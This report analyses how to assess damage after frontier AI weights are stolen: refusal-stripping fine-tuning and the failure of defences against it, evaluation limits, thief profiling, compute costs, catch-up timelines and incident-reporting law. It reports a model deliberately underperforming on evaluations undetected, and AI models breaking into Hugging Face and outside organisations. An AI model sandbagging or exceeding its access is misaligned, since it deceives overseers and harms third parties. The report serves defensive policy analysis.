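Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A seven-figure fine-tuning budget is therefore on the same scale as the model's own training run. For a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, the same budget would be at most a few percent of the total. An assessor who copies the figure without adjusting it may be simulating a much weaker attacker.

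Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own best training methods, which are probably better than those of most thieves, so their study may well overstate the danger from a criminal group. A state could have more money, secret data on software flaws or weapons, and its own specialists. Some states also have AI laboratories that can train strong models from scratch, which the researchers assumed the attacker couldn't do. If the thief is a state like that, the developer's result is better treated as a lower estimate of the danger than as a worst case.

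Researchers have proposed many defences intended to protect weights from this kind of training by making harmful fine-tuning either fail or ruin the model for other purposes. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four open models by continuing the attack for longer than usual. They trained each model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples and scored the usefulness of its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

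All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with, by an average of 0.372. On one model, Llama-3.1, the defences made almost no difference at the highest training speed. The defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, keeping the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable from the start. In some other runs the attack succeeded but also reduced the model's general ability, which could matter to a thief who wants a useful model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and they used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the results might differ for much larger ones.

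*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. A damage assessment should probably assume that any thief who can train a model can remove its refusals, whether or not the developer added a defence against fine-tuning before the theft.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tool. OpenAI says its cyber results for gpt-oss are likely lower bounds for this reason. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1, they found they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information. A tester who knows less than the thief may therefore miss abilities that the thief would find.

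A model may also deliberately do worse on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when adversarial testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use.

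There is little evidence that leading models choose on their own initiative to underperform on tests, but evaluators can't rely on catching one that does. The risk may be greater for a checkpoint from the middle of training, because the developer has had less time to study its behaviour. Training the model on the task may bring out hidden ability, which is one reason to fine-tune before trusting a low score.

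Even the results of a perfect test would eventually become outdated, because the thief can apply new training methods and tools as they appear. The developer should keep its own copy and retest it when methods improve, particularly if the first result was close to a capability threshold.

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much a clean result should change the estimate. Suppose the developer's training records suggest a 20% chance that the stolen model is above a capability threshold. Suppose also that the developer's tests miss 30% of models above the threshold and wrongly flag 10% of those below it.

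In a hypothetical group of 1,000 stolen models like this one, the tests would flag 140 of the 200 dangerous models and miss 60. They would also flag 80 of the 800 safe models and clear the other 720.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 60 | 720 | 60 / 780, or about 8% |
| Positive | 140 | 80 | 140 / 220, or about 64% |

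A negative result lowers the probability from 20% to 8%, which is still far too high to dismiss when the possible harm is very large. A positive result raises it from 20% to 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of a false alarm.

The final estimate depends heavily on the starting one. If the developer had used its records to put the chance of danger at 50%, for instance because the model's loss was the lowest it had ever seen, a negative test result would lower that estimate only to 25%.

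A second negative test with the same error rates would reduce the 8% to about 3%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. That is unlikely if the same team runs both tests with the same prompts and tools. A model that hid its abilities in the first test could hide them again in the second, leaving the probability close to 8%. A different kind of test, or a test by a different team, is therefore usually more informative than a repeat.

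The miss rate is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Evaluators can measure it only with models they already know to be dangerous, and they have very few. If the tests miss 60% of dangerous models rather than 30%, a negative result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 14%. An early test could easily miss that many if the model still refuses questions or nobody has fine-tuned it.

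## Judging who has the model and what they could do with it

If tests show that a stolen model can find and exploit serious software flaws without help, the harm depends on who has the copy. A criminal group might break into companies and demand ransoms. A rival company might ignore that ability and use the model to improve its own models. A state could use it against another country's networks, undetected, for years.

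Analysts have to judge who is likely to have the model, what those people want, whether they can afford to run it, and how much it adds to the tools they already had. Analysts usually have to do this before they know who stole it.

### Which thieves want what

A thief might use the model in secret, copy its abilities into other models, sell it, or publish it. RAND (2024) sorts cyberattacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them. It doesn't assign motives to the classes, so the last column is an inference from what each kind of thief could gain.

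| RAND's class of attack | Who might carry it out | Motives that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Publication, for status or out of curiosity |
| 2. Opportunistic professional attacks | Professional hackers working alone, and skilled groups on low-priority jobs | Sale |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Any of the four |
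| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Secret use, copying |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the few targets they care about most | Secret use, copying |

RAND grouped the members of the third class because defending against each costs about the same. This grouping makes sense for a security team but helps little in assessing damage. A disgruntled employee might publish the weights out of spite or principle, while an industrial spy would deliver them quietly to a rival. A terrorist group might want help with a weapon. After a theft, analysts would do better to consider each separately.

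A criminal group would struggle to undercut the developer with a public service, because the developer has more chips and lower costs. But some customers would pay for a strong model without safeguards, especially one that nobody else sells. The group could also sell the weights, perhaps to a state, so whoever stole the model may not be the one who uses it.

Copying the model would be useful to a rival company or a state with its own AI laboratory. The agencies' accusations against six Chinese companies, reported by eSecurity Planet, suggest demand for copying even without a theft. Someone with the weights could train new models on unlimited outputs, without the account bans and usage limits that hinder distillation through a public service.

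The model would reach the most people if it were published. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. A state that stole a model is unlikely to publish it, because publication would end the state's advantage and help the developer confirm the theft.

### Why attribution can take longer than testing

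RAND's classes describe operations rather than organisations, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. A sophisticated attack therefore rules out weak attackers, but a simple one could come from almost anyone, including a state that sends a crude phishing email because that is enough.

RAND examined 38 methods that could help someone steal weights and judged that eight were probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker. Investigators who found traces of one of those eight methods would have good reason to suspect a state. But RAND made these estimates in 2024 and warned that some could change substantially. AI that finds software flaws has probably since put some advanced methods within reach of smaller groups.

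Analysts who use past public cases to estimate the chance that a state stole the model will probably also get too low a number. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A developer can get its first test results within days, but investigators can't start to work out who was responsible for an intrusion until someone discovers it. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years.

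The Hugging Face break-in shows how much attribution can depend on the culprit's cooperation. OpenAI itself revealed its models' role (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*), but an intelligence service would be very unlikely to come forward. The break-in also fits none of RAND's classes, because the attackers were AI models.

The developer needs to consider several possible thieves and adjust the probability of each as evidence arrives. A ransom demand or an offer to sell the model would be strong evidence of criminals. Months of silence would be only weak evidence of a state or a rival company, because a thief who took the weights incidentally might also stay silent, not knowing what they were.

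### Measuring marginal risk

To estimate the marginal risk from a theft, analysts compare the stolen model with the best alternative available to that thief. Tests of the stolen model alone can't show how much the theft matters, because the thief may already have something nearly as good.

For most criminals, the alternative to the stolen model is the strongest open-weight model, since they can remove its refusals themselves, or a stronger public model if they can get round its safeguards. A state with its own laboratory may have better unreleased models, which the developer cannot test. If the developer tests the state's best public model instead, it will probably overstate the marginal risk.

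The developer compares its retained copy with the best public and open-weight models by running the same tests on each, with the same tools, computing budget and elicitation effort. It should fine-tune the open-weight models too, a step that OpenAI's researchers skipped when they assessed gpt-oss.

A difference in average scores can hide most of the risk. Suppose an open-weight model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks and the stolen model solves 60. The stolen model might solve the same 50 and 10 more, so the thief could now solve 60. Or it might fail at 20 of the 50 and solve 30 new ones, so a thief who used both models could solve 80. The developer therefore has to compare results task by task, on tests hard enough that neither model gets nearly everything right.

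Trials with people can measure marginal risk more directly if both groups get a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a script for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

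The figure comes from one harmless task, so it is weak evidence about weapons or cyberattacks. But a developer could use the same design after a theft. One group would work on a safe substitute task with the stolen model and the other with the best open-weight model, both without refusals. Comparing the groups would give an estimate of what the theft added, and sessions of this length would take far less time than the two-month laboratory trials.

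### Whether the thief can afford to run it

According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to use them. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the need for computing power could make stolen weights much less valuable. He considers a future in which training runs stay at about the size of GPT-4's, while developers improve results by using 100 times as much computing power for each answer. By his rule of thumb, this would help about as much as 25 times more pretraining.

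In that future, the thief saves only the cost of training a model of GPT-4's size, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year. The thief still has to pay to run the model, and running it as widely as customers use today's leading models would cost much more than the thief saved on training.

The argument is strong for small groups. A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights at full precision. A criminal group could compress the model, rent chips or hijack someone else's, as the Fireworks intruders did. But heavy use would be expensive, and the owner of hijacked chips would probably notice.

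It works much less well against a state, which doesn't need to serve millions of customers. Suppose an intelligence agency has 1,000 important tasks, and each takes 10 million tokens. At RAND's 2024 rate, they would cost at most $50,000 in total. If every task needed 100 times as much computing power, the total would be $5 million. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea, a fairly poor state, invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations, and $5 million is around 1% of that.

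A newer model might cost several times more to run, and a state under export controls might struggle to get enough chips at any price. But Ord points out that someone could use a lot of computing power on a few important tasks, and that richer users will be able to buy better answers. He also notes that running a model, unlike training one, is easy to spread across locations. A state could use several ordinary data centres, which would be harder to spot than one enormous one.

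Ord's premise has also become less plausible. He wrote after reports that larger pretraining runs had brought only modest gains. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that using more computing power for pretraining was still improving models, and OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining sped up sharply in 2026.

Ord also considers a future in which developers train a model's successor on answers that took the model a lot of computing to produce. The successor's weights would then contain the benefit of that computing, and a thief would get it without having to repeat the work. Ord's argument for a lower value of stolen weights applies only to computing power that the user has to supply.

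Analysts can reasonably lower their estimate of the threat if the thief is a small group with few chips. But for a state, a shortage of computing power would mainly limit how many tasks the model could work on at once, and would have much less effect on how well it did the most important ones.

### How long the advantage lasts

The thief's advantage shrinks as other models catch up. One way to estimate how quickly they do is with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

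If the stolen model's horizon is *R* times as long as that of the best public model, then at this pace public models will match it in 3.6 × log₂(*R*) months. The table also shows how long this would take at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Stolen model's horizon compared with the best public model's | Time to match it, doubling every 3.6 months | Time to match it, doubling every 6 months |
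|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times as long | 7.2 months | 12 months |
| 8 times as long | 10.8 months | 18 months |

A fourfold lead would therefore last about seven months if the current pace held. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% change would shift the seven months by about three weeks.

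The size of the lead is much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human working times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Testing both models on the same tasks would cancel much of this error. If the error affected only one model, an apparent fourfold lead could last from about three months to nearly a year.

Random error is also large. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra reports a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to 13 months of progress at the current pace. The problem gets worse as models improve, because METR has far fewer very long tasks. The best public models now reach about 27 hours, so a model with a fourfold lead would have a horizon of about 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A developer might not be able to tell a fourfold lead from a tenfold one.

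The same multiple in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship is more regular beyond 30 minutes, so a fourfold lead at today's frontier is probably a real gap in ability.

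A long horizon on tests may still exaggerate what a thief could get the model to do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Attacking a defended network is also messy real work. The catch-up time would stay the same, though, if the stolen model and its public competitors fell short of their test horizons by the same factor.

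METR also publishes horizons at 80% success in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These are probably more relevant to an attack where a single mistake would alert the victim.

Seven months is also the time until a public model catches up, and public models have safeguards. If criminals couldn't get around those safeguards, the thief would keep an advantage over other criminals until an open-weight model caught up. That would take about 13 months if open-weight models were six months behind public ones. METR mostly measures software work, and abilities in biology could spread at a different speed.

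### What catching up leaves out

The thief can do lasting harm during those seven months. For example, they could use the model to plant hidden access in a power company's network and keep that access long after every other hacker had an equally good model. Any military secrets they stole would also stay exposed.

A state or rival company could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

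If a stolen model gave another laboratory the same boost for seven months, the laboratory would make about 12 months of progress in that time, putting it five months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It would keep that gain even after public models had matched the stolen one. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the laboratory would already be using other good models and might not have enough chips for the extra experiments. But if the thief builds its own models, this speedup could easily be the largest part of the damage.

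Marginal risk can also fall while the world becomes more dangerous. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the theft adds little risk, because many more people can do what only the thief could do before. Defenders, who may have had nothing comparable during the thief's lead, can then use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

### Keeping probability apart from confidence

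A probability is an estimate of how likely something is to be true, and confidence in that estimate depends on how good the evidence is. The weaker the evidence, the more the estimate may change when new evidence arrives. Suppose two teams each estimate a 60% chance that a state stole the model. One has complete network logs and has seen the intruder's tools, while the other knows only that the attack was skilful. The second team's estimate is likely to change much more within a month.

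Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets fixed probability ranges for common words in American intelligence analysis, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, the CIA's task force said it had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the final versions of the agency's hacking tools, but a reader could not tell how likely the task force thought this was.

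Analysts reporting on a stolen model might write, "A state probably has the model (60%). Our confidence is low because we have seen only one of the intruder's tools." They could then judge its capability separately: "The model can very likely break into a typical company network without help (90%). Our confidence is high because two teams tested it in different ways and got the same result." If they merged these judgements into a single "medium" threat rating, officials couldn't tell that they needed more evidence about the thief but little more about the model.

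Confidence also depends on who has seen the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An analyst who uses the central estimate of 2 in a damage assessment should also report this range and say that much of the key evidence was redacted.

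### Why one worst case misleads

Reporting the threat as the most capable thief making full use of a model with the highest plausible capability can mislead, because that combination can be much less likely than any of its parts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has the model, a 10% chance that the model's capability is near the top of the estimated range, and a 20% chance that the thief uses it fully. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.6%.

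The parts are probably not independent, because a state is better at drawing out a model's abilities and has more ways to use them. If a state thief would have a 30% chance of reaching the top of the range and then a 50% chance of using the model fully, the combined chance would be 4.5%. That is more than seven times higher than if the parts were independent, so analysts have to estimate how the parts depend on each other before they can say how seriously to take the worst case.

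Some worst cases assume that a thief would train the stolen model as well as a state could and then release it worldwide, but hardly anyone would do both. States are best able to improve a stolen model, but they have the least reason to publish it. The people most likely to publish it, such as angry employees, are unlikely to spend millions of dollars on further training first.

Averaging the damage across scenarios can produce a figure that is far from the damage in any of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the thief will only resell access, causing $10 million of damage, and a 10% chance that a state will use the model in attacks that cause $10 billion. The average is about $1 billion, which is 100 times too high in the first case and 10 times too low in the second. Officials also can't tell from the average whether to warn banks or the armed forces.

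Officials would learn more from four or five separate cases, each with its own thief, use, probability and level of confidence. The list should include a very bad case, because some precautions are cheap enough to justify even if that case has only a 1% chance of happening. But a single thief should have both the means and a reason to carry it out.

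## Reporting the theft to authorities

A developer that loses an untested model may have no duty to report the theft under any American AI law until someone gets hurt. European rules come closer to requiring a prompt report, but they may not cover a model the developer has never released.

### State laws that wait for an injury

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. The text of SB 53, on the legal site Counsel Stack, lists four kinds of incident:

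- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

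A theft of weights becomes reportable only after it has led to a death or an injury, which usually won't have happened by the day the developer discovers the theft.

The entry on catastrophic risk doesn't fill the gap. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If criminals closely directed a stolen model in an attack that cost companies $2 billion but injured nobody, the attack might not count.

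The deadlines apply only once an event meets the definition.

| Law | In force | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours |
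| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 1, 2027 | The Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | 24 hours |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's version of the 24-hour rule as applying to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk. A dangerous theft that has not yet hurt anyone would not trigger the rule, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. Even if tests showed on the second day that the stolen model could help a novice make a pathogen, the rule would not require the developer to call the police. The Illinois Senate Democrats describe a similar pair of deadlines in their state's law, which uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

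Even after an injury, the developer might not know that it had anything to report. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A state that used a stolen model to attack a hospital would presumably hide its own role and the model's, so the period might never start.

Some early checkpoints may fall outside the laws. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. On a literal reading, a checkpoint stolen after 4 × 10²⁵ operations might not count as a frontier model.

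The laws require more of developers before a theft than after one. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York will require developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they protect unreleased weights. These developers will also have to send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. State officials might therefore know something about an internal model before it was stolen, although a developer that hadn't assessed the model would have little to summarise.

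### The version New York first passed

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the New York legislature's original bill, as it stood in July 2025. Developers would have had to report the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had 72 hours to send the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualified.

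This would have been a clear improvement, since nobody had to be hurt first. It would still have been hard to apply to an untested model. The theft of a model would have increased the risk if tests had already shown that it could help make weapons, but without those tests, a developer reluctant to report could have argued that nothing had been demonstrated. The developer would also have had a reason to delay testing until the question was less pressing.

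Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 aligned the law with California's and added the requirement of an injury.

Her complaint was partly fair. The original list also included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which might describe much of what AI agents do every day. But the complaint applied much less to the theft of weights, which is a very specific kind of incident.

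The new office might be able to restore part of what the amendments removed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the office can add reporting requirements by rule, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could probably use this power to require follow-up reports, which the law now leaves to the developer. It is less clear whether the office could require a report of a theft that hurt nobody, because the legislature's definition of a critical safety incident would still apply.

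### Europe's five-day deadline

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example, and defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, weights or associated assets by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. An intruder opening the weight files might therefore count as exfiltration even if investigators couldn't show that any data had left.

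The first report covers the dates, any harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, what the developer has done, and what the developer recommends the authorities do. It also notes anything the developer doesn't yet know. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes this as a duty to report what is known. It adds that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

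The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm, if possible, and assessed and reduced the risk. A developer can't retrieve stolen weights, so the case could stay open for a long time. A long reporting period suits a stolen model fairly well, because the thief may still be improving it. But four weeks is too long between updates in the first month, when test results may arrive every few days.

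The wording leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers a stolen model. The deadline applies if "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, which describes a model that hacks someone better than one that someone steals. However, the definition of exfiltration expressly includes unauthorised actors, which suggests that the duty does cover theft, since it would be odd to define exfiltration so broadly and then exclude most thefts.

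The Act itself poses a more serious difficulty because its definitions override the code's. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A theft with no known victims may not meet that definition. One could argue that the theft seriously harmed the developer's property, but the developer still has its copy of the model. A developer that wanted to stay silent could make an argument in Europe similar to the one available in California, though it would be weaker if the developer had signed the code.

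### Whether European rules reach an unreleased model

The AI Act has two exemptions that a developer of an unreleased model might rely on. Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, weighs the arguments on both sides and concludes that whether the Act applies to internally used models is an open question. A developer whose staff use a model for legal or personnel work may have put it into service, even if no customer sees it. The Act might also apply because people in the EU use the model's output. It is harder to judge whether the research exemption applies when the developer uses the model only to build its successors. Internal use can also last for months, as it did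 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release.

Reporting to authorities came into dispute after the break-outs of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission's AI Office decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that the office's questions to leading developers included whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

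Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also relays an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

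The comparison seems reasonable for a model that attacks a company with European customers, but it is less helpful for a theft. If a thief copies an unreleased model from an American server and uses it in secret, the theft has no visible effect on the European market. The Commission could argue that a model is equally dangerous to Europe whether it escapes by itself or is stolen. But its official's test depends on an effect, and a theft with no known harm may not have had one yet.

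The case for a duty to report is stronger if the stolen weights are a version of a model already on the market. Under the code, references to a model generally include its most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. A copy of a released model with its refusals reduced for testing would therefore probably be covered, but a checkpoint of an entirely new model might not be.

Lawyers disagree about whether even the most publicized incident, the Hugging Face break-in, had to be reported under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the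 reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the break-in. OpenAI filed no formal report of a separate incident involving RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

A formal investigation may settle some of this. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on December 6 that the Commission could open cases against both companies in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission won on that theory, it could probably ask similar questions about how a developer had guarded an unreleased model. But a ruling on risk assessment wouldn't settle whether developers have five days to report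 a theft.

### Securities and infrastructure rules

Two kinds of American rule that Congress and regulators didn't write for AI might require a report sooner than the AI laws do.

Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and an incident can be material even if it hurt no one.

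These rules would cover Alphabet and Meta but not a privately owned developer. They also depend on whether the theft matters to shareholders, which is a poor measure of the damage a stolen model could do. The theft of a startup's only strong model could be material even if the model were harmless, while a very large company might decide that losing one research checkpoint was immaterial, however dangerous the checkpoint was.

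The disclosure is public, so the thief can read it. But the rules let a company omit technical details that would impede its response, and they let the Attorney General delay the disclosure if making it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A developer that had lost a powerful model would have good reason to ask for a delay. It would have to tell the Justice Department about the theft to get one, and this might be the most useful effect of the rule.

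The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 may fit better. It provides for confidential reports to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. The details depend on regulations that the agency proposed in 2024 and later postponed to 2026. The proposal included the information technology sector and counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as an incident, even without injury. The theft of a leading model's weights could plausibly qualify, but the proposal doesn't mention model weights, and a developer might dispute that it belongs to the sector.

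Defence contractors have their own 72-hour rule, which applies only if the stolen model is connected to the right kind of contract.

Congress doesn't appear to have created a general duty to report stolen weights, and the federal government may weaken the state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says New York's and California's laws could be prime targets for a challenge under a presidential order against state AI regulation. New York has prepared for a federal replacement by letting its new office accept reports made under federal standards that are at least as strict as its own.

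### Whether theft alone should be enough

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws make reporting depend on information that only an investigation could supply. They give the example of the Hugging Face break-in. To decide whether it was reportable, one would have to know whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether the event showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of reporting is to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require a developer to have it before reporting.

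The argument is even stronger for a stolen untested model, because officials want a report partly so that they can help find out what the model can do and who has it. If the law requires a report only after there is proof of danger, officials will get the fewest reports about the models that developers understand least.

One proposal would make theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. More generally, developers would report whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks, such as signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a security failure. The theft of an untested model would qualify as a security failure even before anyone knew what the model could do.

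They also warn that a badly designed rule can discourage testing. If a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company can avoid the duty by assessing the risk poorly or not at all. After a theft, a developer would have a reason not to test its own copy of the model if it had to report the theft only when tests had shown a dangerous ability.

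There is a reasonable case for narrower rules. Each report takes time from the engineers who are trying to remove the intruder. It also contains trade secrets, which a government office could leak or lose to hackers. If developers report every suspicious login, officials may miss the one report that matters. There is also no settled design to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals had conflicting goals and features, and that only China and the EU had mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

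Requiring developers to report confirmed thefts seems unlikely to generate too many reports, because no leading developer has publicly confirmed one. Requiring them to report suspected access is more likely to do so. A large developer's own computing jobs read checkpoints constantly, and a rule covering every unexplained read could produce hundreds of reports a year, almost none of them involving a theft.

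To reduce the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require only a simple notice at first where a full report would interfere with the response. The company would provide the details once it has dealt with the incident or if officials ask. They would save narrow definitions for the more burdensome disclosures.

A rough calculation shows why a cheap first notice matters. Suppose telling officials about a real theft a week earlier prevents $20 million of damage on average, and a full report costs the developer and the agencies $500,000. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above 2.5%. If a short notice costs $50,000 and prevents the same damage, it is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.25%.

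These figures are invented, and for an untested model nobody knows the preventable damage, set here at $20 million. If it were only $2 million, a full report would need a 25% chance of a real theft to be worthwhile, while at $200 million a 0.25% chance would be enough. Because the right threshold depends so much on the model's unknown abilities, it seems better for the law to set a fairly low one for short notices than to leave each developer to work it out during an attack.

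### Reports that depend on a national security case

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing a leading model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a serious national security risk. The case would consist of specific claims, each with evidence, such as the claim that the model can't meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise attack the power grid. The developer would have to report any event that weakened a claim, immediately if possible and within 24 hours at most.

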